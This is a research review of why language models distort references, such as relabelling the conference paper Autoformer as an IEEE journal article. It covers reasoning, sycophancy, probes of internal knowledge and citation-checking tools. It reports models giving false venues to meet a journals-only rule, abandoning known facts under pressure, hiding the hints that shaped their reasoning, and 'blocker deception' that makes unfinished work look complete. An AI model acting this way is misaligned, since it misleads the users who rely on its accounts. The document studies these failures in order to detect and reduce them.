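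The version that reasoned still followed instructions about as well, with its IFEval score falling only from 62.4 to 59.8. A developer who watched only that score and the score on tool-use tasks would have seen a much more capable model and missed the rise in invented tools.

Telling this model not to use tools it hadn't received reduced hallucination in the no-tools test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The better response used the right tool if it was available and otherwise admitted that it was missing. Hallucination fell to 55.8% without tools and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the score on tool-use tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of the gain from the original training. The model also still invented tools more often than it had before that training.

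In 2025, OpenAI ran related tests on GPT-5, including questions with missing images and tasks with broken tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool among its checks for deceptive interactions with users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In software work, a blocker is something that stops a task from going ahead, such as a missing file. A model that fails to mention a blocker can mislead a user as badly as one that invents a fact, if the finished work looks complete. A grader that looked only at the finished work could reward this omission for the same reason that distortion is rewarded in the illustration above.

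A model can ask a question instead of giving a false answer or refusing. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If a user requested ten journal articles, such a model might ask whether conference papers would be acceptable. Niimi's ban on explanations ruled out such questions.

### Training to reason and switching reasoning on

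Yin and colleagues separately tested the effects of reasoning training and of switching reasoning on. The first two rows of the table compare an ordinary model with one that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. The last two rows compare the same model with thinking off and on.

| | What changed | No tools: hallucinated | Irrelevant tool: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
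| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning training | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning training | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Reasoning training came with increases of 24 to 40 percentage points wherever the starting rate was low enough to allow them. Switching thinking on raised all four rates, but three of the increases were under 5 points. With 296 requests in each test, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to about four more responses. Only the 21-point rise for Qwen3 8B is clearly larger than chance would produce. The irrelevant-tool prompt may have contributed to that rise, since it told reasoning models to think and then call a function.

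The first two rows still combine the effect of the training with that of the written reasoning, as do the model pairs in *AbstentionBench*.

Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning text by limiting s1.1's reasoning to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model answered more questions correctly, but it abstained less often on unanswerable word problems, and its abstention didn't improve on another set of mathematics questions. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. These results mostly fit other evidence that longer thinking often makes a model more willing to answer.

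Reasoning can also make a model decline more often. In Zhao, Hooi and Ng's tests, where the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, Qwen3-8B declined many more factual questions with thinking on. But when Yin and colleagues gave the same model an irrelevant tool, it misused or invented tools more often with thinking on. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the task and on whether the prompt makes declining easy.

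Niimi's experiment changed only the reasoning setting within each model. If past rewards had made GPT-5.2 less likely to admit failure, that could have affected its answers at both settings, so it can't by itself explain why distortions more than doubled when reasoning was on. Training could still have contributed if it rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in compliant but false answers, because that effect would appear mainly when the model reasoned. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding only one for honestly admitting when a task can't be done, and then test both on the journals-only prompt with reasoning off and on.

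## Whether models know the facts they distort

A model rewarded for plausible answers could learn to give false ones whether or not it knows the true ones. Niimi makes the stronger claim that reasoning models "systematically distort known facts". For *Autoformer*, this would mean that the model knew the paper appeared at NeurIPS but named an IEEE journal instead. But the model might have remembered the paper without remembering its venue. Asking it directly for the venue, several times and in different words, would help show whether it knew, but Niimi's experiment didn't include this test.

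### What GPT-4.1 remembers about a paper

Niimi's claim relies on earlier work with GPT-4.1. For *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (October 2025), Niimi had the model list five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked the 100 records against Google Scholar. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, a later and longer version of the study, analyses the same records in more depth, so the two papers are not independent tests.

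The idea behind both is that a highly cited paper appears in many reference lists, blogs and tutorials, so its details are repeated more often in the training data. Niimi scored each record by how closely its text resembled the true reference, with 1 for a near-perfect match. Among papers that exist, the score correlated positively with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75).

Niimi identifies two citation thresholds. The lower, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores and marks where the model starts to recall records instead of piecing them together. The upper, about 1,200, marks where records become nearly word-perfect. It is based on a single paper with 1,248 citations, the least cited in the near-perfect group.

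The model may not know the whole record even for a paper with more than 1,200 citations. Niimi also split the records at the median of 818 citations and scored their authenticity from 0 to 2. The more cited half averaged 1.245. Invented papers have no citations, so every record in that half described a real paper. The average therefore implies that only about a quarter of them were right in every detail. GPT-4.1 also gave the wrong venue for the paper on retrieval-augmented generation (12,218 citations), for "Switch Transformers" (3,143) and for a review of self-supervised learning (2,613).

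Some details are harder to recall than others. Niimi measured how strongly the accuracy of each field depended on the paper's citation count, using the 68 records that described a real paper but contained at least one error.

| Field | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal or other venue | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
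| Year | 0.04 |

Titles and first authors started to become more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Venues and full author lists were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, but rarely give the venue outside a reference list.

These figures somewhat understate how well GPT-4.1 recalls the venues of famous papers, because they leave out the 15 records with no errors. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when a topic was most active, but the prompt may also explain the result for years. It asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as the year in its template, and all four faulty records that Niimi analyses in detail give 2023.

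GPT-4.1 can also blend papers it has seen many times. Niimi calls this *memory interference* and compares it to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into one that matches none of them. In one answer about a marketing method, GPT-4.1 combined authors from one real paper with the opening of another's title and the name of a real journal, although the request didn't call for altering a reference.

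A model can therefore know a paper well without knowing its venue. The gap may be smaller in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, because newer models generally recall more. But nobody has measured these thresholds for these two models, so Niimi can't infer from GPT-4.1's memory that they knew where Autoformer appeared.

### Three explanations of a false journal name

The Autoformer record has at least three possible explanations.

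In *knowing alteration*, the model has the true venue available when it answers but writes a false one because the user wants a journal. In the *weak memory* account, the model recalls the title and authors but recalls the venue only vaguely, so the rule makes it more likely to guess a journal. In the *shortcut* account, the model could name NeurIPS if asked, but never retrieves it. The model recalls a famous paper on forecasting, the record needs a journal, and a well-known journal in the same field is the easiest continuation.

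The accounts make different predictions, though the table is an interpretation and not taken from any of these studies.

| | Knowing alteration | Weak memory | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the venue | Right answer | Often wrong or inconsistent | Right answer |
| Papers most affected | Could include the most famous | Less cited papers | Famous papers in fields with an obvious journal |
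| Model must state the original venue before filling in the record | Little change | Little change | Far fewer false journals |
| True venue detectable inside the model as it writes the false one | Yes | No | Weakly or not at all |

The journals-only experiment provides indirect evidence about these accounts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 listed 167 conference papers and gave 7 of them (4%) a journal name. With reasoning, it gave 23 conference papers a journal name and correctly labelled at most 33, so it mislabelled at least 41%. For Gemini, the share rose from 7% to at least 28%.

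The models seem to alter venues knowingly, since both could usually name a conference when they weren't reasoning, but filtering could produce the same pattern. If a model misremembers a few conference papers as journal articles, then when it checks its candidates against the rule, it drops the conference papers it remembers correctly and keeps the misremembered ones, which appear to qualify.

If false journal names were as common among the candidates as they were without reasoning, GPT-5.2 would have had to consider about 550 conference papers, or 22 per topic, to end up with 23 that had false journal names. Gemini would have had to consider about 350, or 14 per topic, and both figures are high for lists of ten. The models would have needed fewer candidates if they remembered the venues of less famous papers less well, as GPT-4.1 did. It therefore remains plausible that they were filtering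 papers based on a weak memory of where they were published.

The shortcut account explains these results less well. Reasoning gives a model a chance to recall where a paper appeared before it writes the record, which should make shortcuts rarer, yet distortions more than doubled in GPT-5.2 and nearly doubled in Gemini. The account could still be right if the notes repeated the word "journal" without ever mentioning the original venue.

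### Giving up known facts under pressure

Niimi links distortion to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear, citing work in which models wrote plausible justifications for violating their instructions. The comparison is imperfect because someone who asks for journal articles hasn't stated a false belief for the model to agree with, and a model that relabels Autoformer is trying to follow an instruction rather than justify violating one. Still, research on sycophancy can show whether models ever give up facts that they demonstrably know.

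De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether models know the facts they distort, using 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly at least once in 20 free attempts (the median was 19 correct) and preferred the right answer to a false one in a neutral prompt. When the prompt then attributed the false answer to an expert, models switched to it 55% of the time. The rate was 47% when the user claimed to be very sure of the false answer and 17% when the user was very unsure.

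Models can therefore abandon facts that, by a reasonable test, they know, so they could also alter facts knowingly. But every prompt that had this effect endorsed a particular false answer. Prompts that only mentioned the user's profession or offered a reward, without endorsing an answer, changed fewer than 1% of responses. The journals-only rule excludes NeurIPS but doesn't suggest the IEEE journal, so we can't infer from either result how much pressure the rule exerts.

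De Marez and colleagues also give a way to measure how firmly a model holds a fact. The *truth margin* is

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The model states the truth when S is positive and distorts it when pressure lowers S below zero. Suppose a model gives NeurIPS a probability of 60% and the IEEE journal 2%. The margin is log 30, or about 3.4. If the journals-only rule lowers it by 2, the model still writes NeurIPS. If another model gives them 30% and 10%, the margin is 1.1, and the same rule makes the model write the IEEE journal instead. Both models would probably name NeurIPS if asked directly. On this view, knowingly altering a fact and remembering it weakly differ in degree, and a distorted record could involve some of each.

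Training models to follow instructions generally increased this margin. On the same items, it reduced the share of switched answers from 23.3% to 16.3%, although several small models became more vulnerable. The study didn't include any large commercial models or any output constraints like Niimi's.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, examined how uncertainty affects yielding. They asked seven models the same ten-option questions 50 or 100 times each and measured how much the answers varied, using *entropy*:

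H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Here p(a) is the share of attempts in which the model chose option a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. In a separate conversation, the model answered a four-option version of the question and then had to choose between its answer and a newly suggested wrong one.

Models switched more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, the average switch rate was 10.1% when H, the measure of uncertainty, was 0 and 37.6% when H was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 13.9% to 29.9% on business questions, but only from 16.6% to 18.1% on medical diagnosis. Plausible suggestions and appeals to an expert also tended to increase switching.

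Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by counting these uncertain cases. That is fair, but the correction can be small. On diagnosis questions, leaving them out lowers the average switch rate only from 31.3% to 29.0%. A model that always gives the same answer (H = 0) may still be wrong, so consistency doesn't prove that it knows the truth.

The finding means that when a model distorts a reference, apparently to please the user, this can be partly because it doesn't know the venue. If so, the model should give false journal names more often for papers whose venue it gives inconsistently. Niimi's confidence scores might have provided an initial check of this.

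### Reasoning towards an answer already favoured

*Motivated reasoning* occurs when a model writes a justification for an answer that something else led it to favour. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) measured it with pairs of prompts. One contained a multiple-choice question, and the other added a hint favouring one option, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". If the model chose A only when it saw the hint, they labelled its reasoning motivated.

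The experiments tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and included only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted cases of motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

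Another probe was used to predict which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, it was right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had rejected the hint. In the middle of the reasoning, its accuracy fell to near chance. A model can therefore hold information about a hint that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

A model given Niimi's prompt could similarly settle on a list of famous papers early, then use its notes to make them appear to meet the "journal" requirement. But reasoning counts as "motivated" when the answer changed, even if the original answer was wrong or the model was unsure of it. Hints worked less often on algebra problems, which a model can check, than on common-sense questions. A model with a weak memory of Autoformer's venue could therefore produce motivated reasoning without distorting anything it knew.

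Reasoning can also make a weak guess look certain, as with the wrong bond amount in the study by Zhao, Hooi and Ng. So when a model confidently names a false venue, that is not evidence that it knew the true one.

### Signs of an unanswerable question inside the model

Some evidence that models don't act on what they know comes from mathematics. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on competition problems with missing or altered information, taken from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The instructions were to add no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models often made up the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

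Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these failed cases and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. The models could also often explain what was wrong with a question. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, which told the model that it was.

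They also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Probe AUROC | Abstained on altered competition problems | Abstained on altered word problems | Correct on solvable competition problems |
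|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.879 | 16.9% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.912 | 21.1% → 73.9% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.908 | 37.0% → 74.3% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2% → 75.3% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2% → 78.2% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

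The arrows show the effect of an intervention. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a message into the model's reasoning. The message warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop and answer "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything unstated. The system also let the model end its reasoning early. Abstention rose in every case, while accuracy on solvable competition problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

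The warning mattered more than the early stop. When its reasoning was cut short without the warning, Qwen3-8B made up answers to more of the unanswerable competition problems, 30.3% compared with 16.6% with no intervention.

The phrase "err knowingly" slightly overstates these results. A probe can find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use when it answers. The intervention also gave the model the probe's result, so the gains don't show that the model would have reached it alone. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 16.9% of the altered competition problems, so its probe must have identified many problems on which the model failed to abstain.

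If the same gap exists for references, Autoformer's correct venue, NeurIPS, might be detectable inside a model even as it writes the name of an IEEE journal. Liu and colleagues' results justify looking for this but don't make it likely, because a model can discover a missing quantity by reading the problem, whereas it has to recall Autoformer's venue, which isn't in Niimi's prompt.

### Neurons linked to hallucination and over-compliance

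*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of false answers in individual neurons, the units whose activity a model combines to produce each token. The researchers asked six open models each quiz question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly and never declined to answer.

For each token in the answer, they measured a neuron's contribution as

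c = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

where h is the output of the neuron's layer and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j alone. The double bars denote the size of each. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the *H-Neurons*. They made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

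On new quiz questions from the same collection, the classifiers distinguished true answers from false ones with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Most also worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, with up to 97% accuracy. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance on those questions, at 43%.

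To test whether H-Neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 (switched off) and 3. They looked for *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be untrue or unsafe. The tests included questions with false premises (one asked about a cat's feathers), misleading background text, a user who doubted a correct answer, and harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily. For example, as the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B yielded to a doubtful user more often at first, then less often.

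The H-Neurons also predicted false answers in the models when they had only been pretrained, and later training changed these neurons little. So the tendency probably doesn't come only from rewards in post-training.

The way Gao and colleagues chose their questions points more towards weak memory than knowing alteration, although this link between false answers and compliance seems to favour the latter. A model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten most likely doesn't know the answer or can't retrieve it. The H-Neurons may therefore mark a readiness to answer without knowing the answer. The study had no cases where a model demonstrably knew a fact and altered it to meet a requirement.

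In September 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, supporting some of these findings and narrowing others. Detection worked again, very well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.974 for Gemma) but poorly on general web questions (0.628).

Switching off the selected neurons also changed the models' answers slightly. Gemma's accuracy on quiz questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons in the same layers. But their table shows that switching off random neurons also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, which suggests that more than half of the drop was not specific to H-Neurons.

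Some of the fall in accuracy could come from models declining to answer more often, since Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as wrong. Accuracy could therefore fall even if these neurons promote false answers. The researchers also didn't check whether switching off the neurons damaged the models' general abilities, and they didn't repeat the tests of over-compliance.

The claim that hallucination is located in these particular neurons did not hold up. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and the H-Neurons are a sample of them. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method hadn't selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the method's penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the search on resampled data gave sets of neurons that overlapped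 only partly, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

### The missing experiment

None of this work on model internals involved distorted references. Weak memory is currently the explanation with the most direct support, because GPT-4.1 got the venues of real papers wrong even when no rule restricted it to journals. It is also possible that models alter references knowingly, since they do abandon facts they know under pressure, but nobody has shown this happening with a reference.

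A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would choose a few hundred papers with a wide range of citation counts, some from conferences and some from journals, and leave out any that appeared in both. For each paper, they would ask a model 20 times where it was published, using several wordings and a new conversation each time. This check, modeled on the one by De Marez and colleagues, would show which papers' venues the model reliably knows.

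The researchers would then ask for full records of the same papers, with and without the journals-only rule and with reasoning on and off. They would supply the titles, whereas Niimi let the model choose the papers. They might supply 20 titles at a time, only six of them journal articles, and ask for ten records. Under the rule, a model could return only six accurate records. Without the rule, it could return any ten, so the researchers could see how often it gave a false venue anyway. Several different selections from the same titles would give them enough cases in which a paper appears in every condition.

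Niimi's wording would be justified if the rule led the model to give false journal names for conference papers whose venue it had named correctly nearly every time when asked directly. To support the claim about reasoning as well, reasoning would have to make these false names more common, and only when the rule was present. If the false names appeared mainly for papers where the model's direct answers had been wrong or inconsistent, weak memory would be the better explanation.

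Reversing the rule to "conference papers only" would be a useful check. If a rule can push a model towards whatever kind of venue the user asks for, the model should start giving journal articles conference names. If it doesn't, the original effect may have more to do with journals, or with a record template that has a field called "journal".

To test whether the model knowingly alters the venue or just skips the step of recalling it, the researchers could require it to fill in a "first appeared in" field before the rest of the record. If it wrote NeurIPS there and the false journal names disappeared, it had probably been skipping that step. If it wrote NeurIPS and still gave an IEEE journal two fields later, it had the true venue available when it wrote the false one. With an open model, they could also train a probe to read the venue from the model's internal activity and apply it when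 the model writes the false name.

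## Detecting distorted facts and letting models decline

A user can catch the false *Autoformer* record by checking a bibliographic database, without knowing whether the model remembered the true venue. But many automatic checks would miss the error, because they test only whether a cited paper exists and *Autoformer* is a real paper.

### A false venue with a score of 0.95

In their study of date windows, Zhao and colleagues used a program that looked up each citation in two databases and scored every candidate record it found:

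s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v.

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the venue names, each from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A citation counted as existing if its best candidate scored at least 0.85, and as unresolved if it scored at least 0.60 but below 0.85. Citations with a lower score or no candidate counted as fabricated.

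The Autoformer record has the right authors and year and, apart from a dropped hyphen, the right title. If we treat the titles as identical, it scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.95 before counting the venue. The formula doesn't include the volume, issue or page numbers. The record would still pass if the year were off by one (0.875), or if the year were right but half the surnames were wrong (0.85).

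The venue field would need a weight above 0.15 for a completely wrong venue to pull an otherwise perfect record below the threshold. At that weight, true citations that write "NeurIPS" for *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* could also fail.

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the program's labels by hand and agreed with 75, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 32 citations the program called existing, 31 existed, and 29 of the 33 it called fabricated were fabricated. The unresolved label was much less reliable, since 16 of those 35 citations were fabricated and 4 existed. If unresolved citations split the same way throughout the study, the fabricated share would range from 33% to 75% across models and prompts, instead of 16% to 55%. The audit supports the program's judgements about existence, but it doesn't show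 how many of the 31 existing papers had a false venue.

Other studies take the same approach. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a very large survey of references in scientific papers, counts only titles that match nothing, so it leaves out distortion by design. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) indicates how much a title check can miss. When Qwen2.5-32B listed five references at a time, 45.8% of the titles were correct, compared with 39.8% of the venues and 16.0% of the author lists. Only 10.5% of the references passed overall.

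### Checking the detail that the rule concerns

A better check uses the title and authors to identify the paper, and then compares the other fields one at a time.

| Field | Model's record | True record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and authors | Autoformer, by Wu, Xu and colleagues | The same | Match |
| Year | 2021 | 2021 | Match |
| Venue | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* | NeurIPS proceedings | Conflict |
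| Volume | 35 | 34 | Conflict |
| Issue | 10 | None | Conflict |
| Pages | 1–15 | 22419–22430 | Conflict |

The most important field to check depends on the constraint. Under a journals-only rule, a program should accept a record only if a database confirms the stated venue and that venue is a journal. If the rule sets a date range, the program should confirm the year. Niimi gives a legal example in which a model presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision because the user asked for binding precedent. A program that confirmed only that the case exists would accept this citation, so it must also check which court made the ruling.

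A correct record can still show a conflict, because a paper can have several versions and a venue several names. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, handled this by collecting every citable version of each paper and listing 141 name variants for 40 venues. Among 2,793 records written by models, 99 venues still matched nothing, and 94 of those were real errors. One was *JCO Oncology Practice* in place of its sister publication, the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. A good list of names therefore mostly solves the abbreviation problem. But their program accepted a field if it matched any version, so a record could pass with the journal from one version and the volume from another. Comparing the whole record with one version at a time would prevent this.

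A database that lacks a field can neither confirm nor contradict the model's entry for it. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) built a checker that distinguishes missing information from contradictions. They tested it on citations from real papers, collected for an earlier benchmark, *CiteAudit* (2026). With GPT-5.6 Luna as its language model, the checker found 378 of 467 faulty citations and wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 valid ones. Without any lookup, the same model also wrongly flagged 54 valid citations but found only 120 of the faulty ones, which is further evidence that models are poor at checking references from memory.

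The result provides little evidence about false venues, though. Of the 252 faulty citations whose true source Tong and colleagues could identify, 185 had only the authors wrong, and just 15 had errors in publication details such as venue, year or pages. The checker also allows for legitimate differences in venue between versions of a paper, so it can mistake a false journal name for one of these.

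### A fabrication rate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

ICLR and NeurIPS used automatic reference checks in 2026 and sent flagged references to human reviewers. Such checks can wrongly flag more real references than there are fabricated ones. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones, or about 0.14% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

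The first audit had read its references from PDF files. Missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, so genuine identifiers failed to resolve. The program probably also counted fragments of tables as citations. It found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers, and three of those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications. None of the 939 citations it had labelled phantoms was a fabrication, and the second audit automatically verified 652 of them as real works.

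For the second audit, İlter read the authors' source files and recorded failed lookups as "not checked" rather than as evidence that a paper didn't exist. The 326 doubtful references went to manual review. İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude, and no second reviewer checked them.

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which combine pieces of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of them had the correct preprint identifier of the paper they misdescribed, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

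The 0.14% does not measure how often references are distorted. İlter's program compared titles and identifiers, and authors in doubtful cases, but not venues, so it would probably have verified the Autoformer record. The references also came from finished papers, whose authors may have corrected some errors.

When false references are rare, even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms. If İlter's 9,012 references had gone through a checker with CiteAnchor's error rates, it would have caught 10 or 11 of the 13 fabrications and wrongly flagged about 170 valid references, so only about one flag in 17 would have been right. False references can be much more common in raw model output. In Niimi's experiment, more than a fifth of the records produced with reasoning on were distorted or invented. If the same checker caught distortions as readily as other errors, about nine in ten of its flags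 on those records would be right.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

Models still give false references even when they can search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents with search. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The systems had probably invented most of these, though some may have pointed to real pages that the archive missed.

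The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their own citations. On 435 questions, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

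Part of the improvement may come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question in the main test and 11 with the tool, though the main test covered more questions.

A citation with a working link can still name the wrong venue, and Rao and colleagues left bibliographic details for later study. Rao and Callison-Burch examined those details by giving three models with search the title and first author of 931 papers and asking for a full record of each. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. They named the correct venue for 97.4% of highly cited papers and 67.0% of papers from 2025 and 2026. Given this gap, the models seem to have relied heavily on memory even though search was on.

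Adding a second step helped more. A program fetched the official record for each paper without using a language model, and the model then used that record to revise its draft. The share of fully correct records rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step.

This is the best evidence for any remedy here, although no rule in the prompt favoured one kind of venue. Tong and colleagues estimate that checking 3,356 citations costs about $12, or roughly a third of a cent each. Coverage is a bigger limitation than cost, since the program fetched official records for only about half of the medical papers.

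### Permission to return fewer items

Lookup catches a false record after the model has written it. Other remedies are meant to stop the model from writing one, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on distorted references.

The simplest way to let a model decline is to drop the required number of items. Niimi recommends letting models answer "I don't know" or return a fallback the developer has defined in advance, but tested neither option. The closest test with reasoning models comes from mathematics. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compared four prompts that gave increasingly strong hints that a problem might be unsolvable. With stronger hints, every model abstained more, mainly on the unsolvable problems, and fabricated less. But a model can often recognise an unsolvable problem without recalling any facts, so the result may not carry over to references.

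Asking for fewer references may not help much. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, 8.0% of Qwen2.5-32B's references passed when it was asked for 15, and 10.5% passed when it was asked for 5. Letting the model choose when to stop could help more, because it could leave out its lowest-confidence references.

Reasoning may make permission to decline less effective. *DeclineCraft* has 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that postdate the documents available to the models, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. The right response is to admit not knowing. Without retrieval, switching thinking on made correct abstention significantly less common in 8 of 13 models and significantly more common in none. Across all 13, it fell by an average of 14 percentage points. In many of the cases where models no longer abstained, they denied that the item existed.

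A prompt for journal articles should therefore ask how many the model can recall rather than how many exist. Giving the models related documents also helped them recognise questions they couldn't answer. Average correct abstention rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, even though the documents did not contain the answers.

### Escape values and refusals that software can read

GPT-5.5 used escape values reliably in Usman's tests, but most open models did not. With such values, a model filling in a bibliographic record wouldn't have to make up volume and page numbers. They would probably help less with the journal name, because a model that can produce a plausible name is less likely to enter null. Escape values also leave records incomplete, and a single null is ambiguous, since it could mean that the model couldn't supply the issue number or that the venue doesn't use one. Two values, "unknown" and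 "not applicable", would separate these cases.

If the model can't complete the request at all, it needs a way to decline without crashing the software that reads its output. Usman recommends a *structured refusal*, like the JSON object with a status and a reason that Claude Opus 4.8 returned for untranscribed calls. Under constrained decoding, the developer would need to include this refusal among the allowed outputs. Refusing the whole request would discard any articles the model did recall, so the format should allow partial answers.

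### Recording the venue before judging eligibility

Niimi's template had a single venue field, called "journal", so a conference paper could be listed only under a misleading label. A better template would have one field for the venue's name and another for its type: journal, conference or preprint server. A program could then check which records meet the rule.

This should help if the model normally skips recalling the venue, but probably not under the other two explanations, weak memory and knowing alteration.

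An experiment by Tong and colleagues offers some indirect support for splitting the task. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same retrieved records but had it judge each citation in one step, without separate field checks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, fell from 0.841 to 0.643. However, the model was checking citations against evidence, which is easier than recalling them.

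A developer could go further and leave the rule out of the prompt. The model would list papers of any kind, and the program would keep only the journal articles. With no rule to satisfy, the model would not need to present a conference paper as a journal article, but very few of the papers it listed might be usable. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, only 31 of its 250 records avoided all three kinds of error, even though the prompt specified journals. At that rate, the program would need about 80 candidates to find ten usable articles. Ordinary mistakes about venues would also remain.

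### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues increased abstention without retraining, by inserting warnings. Neither study involved references.

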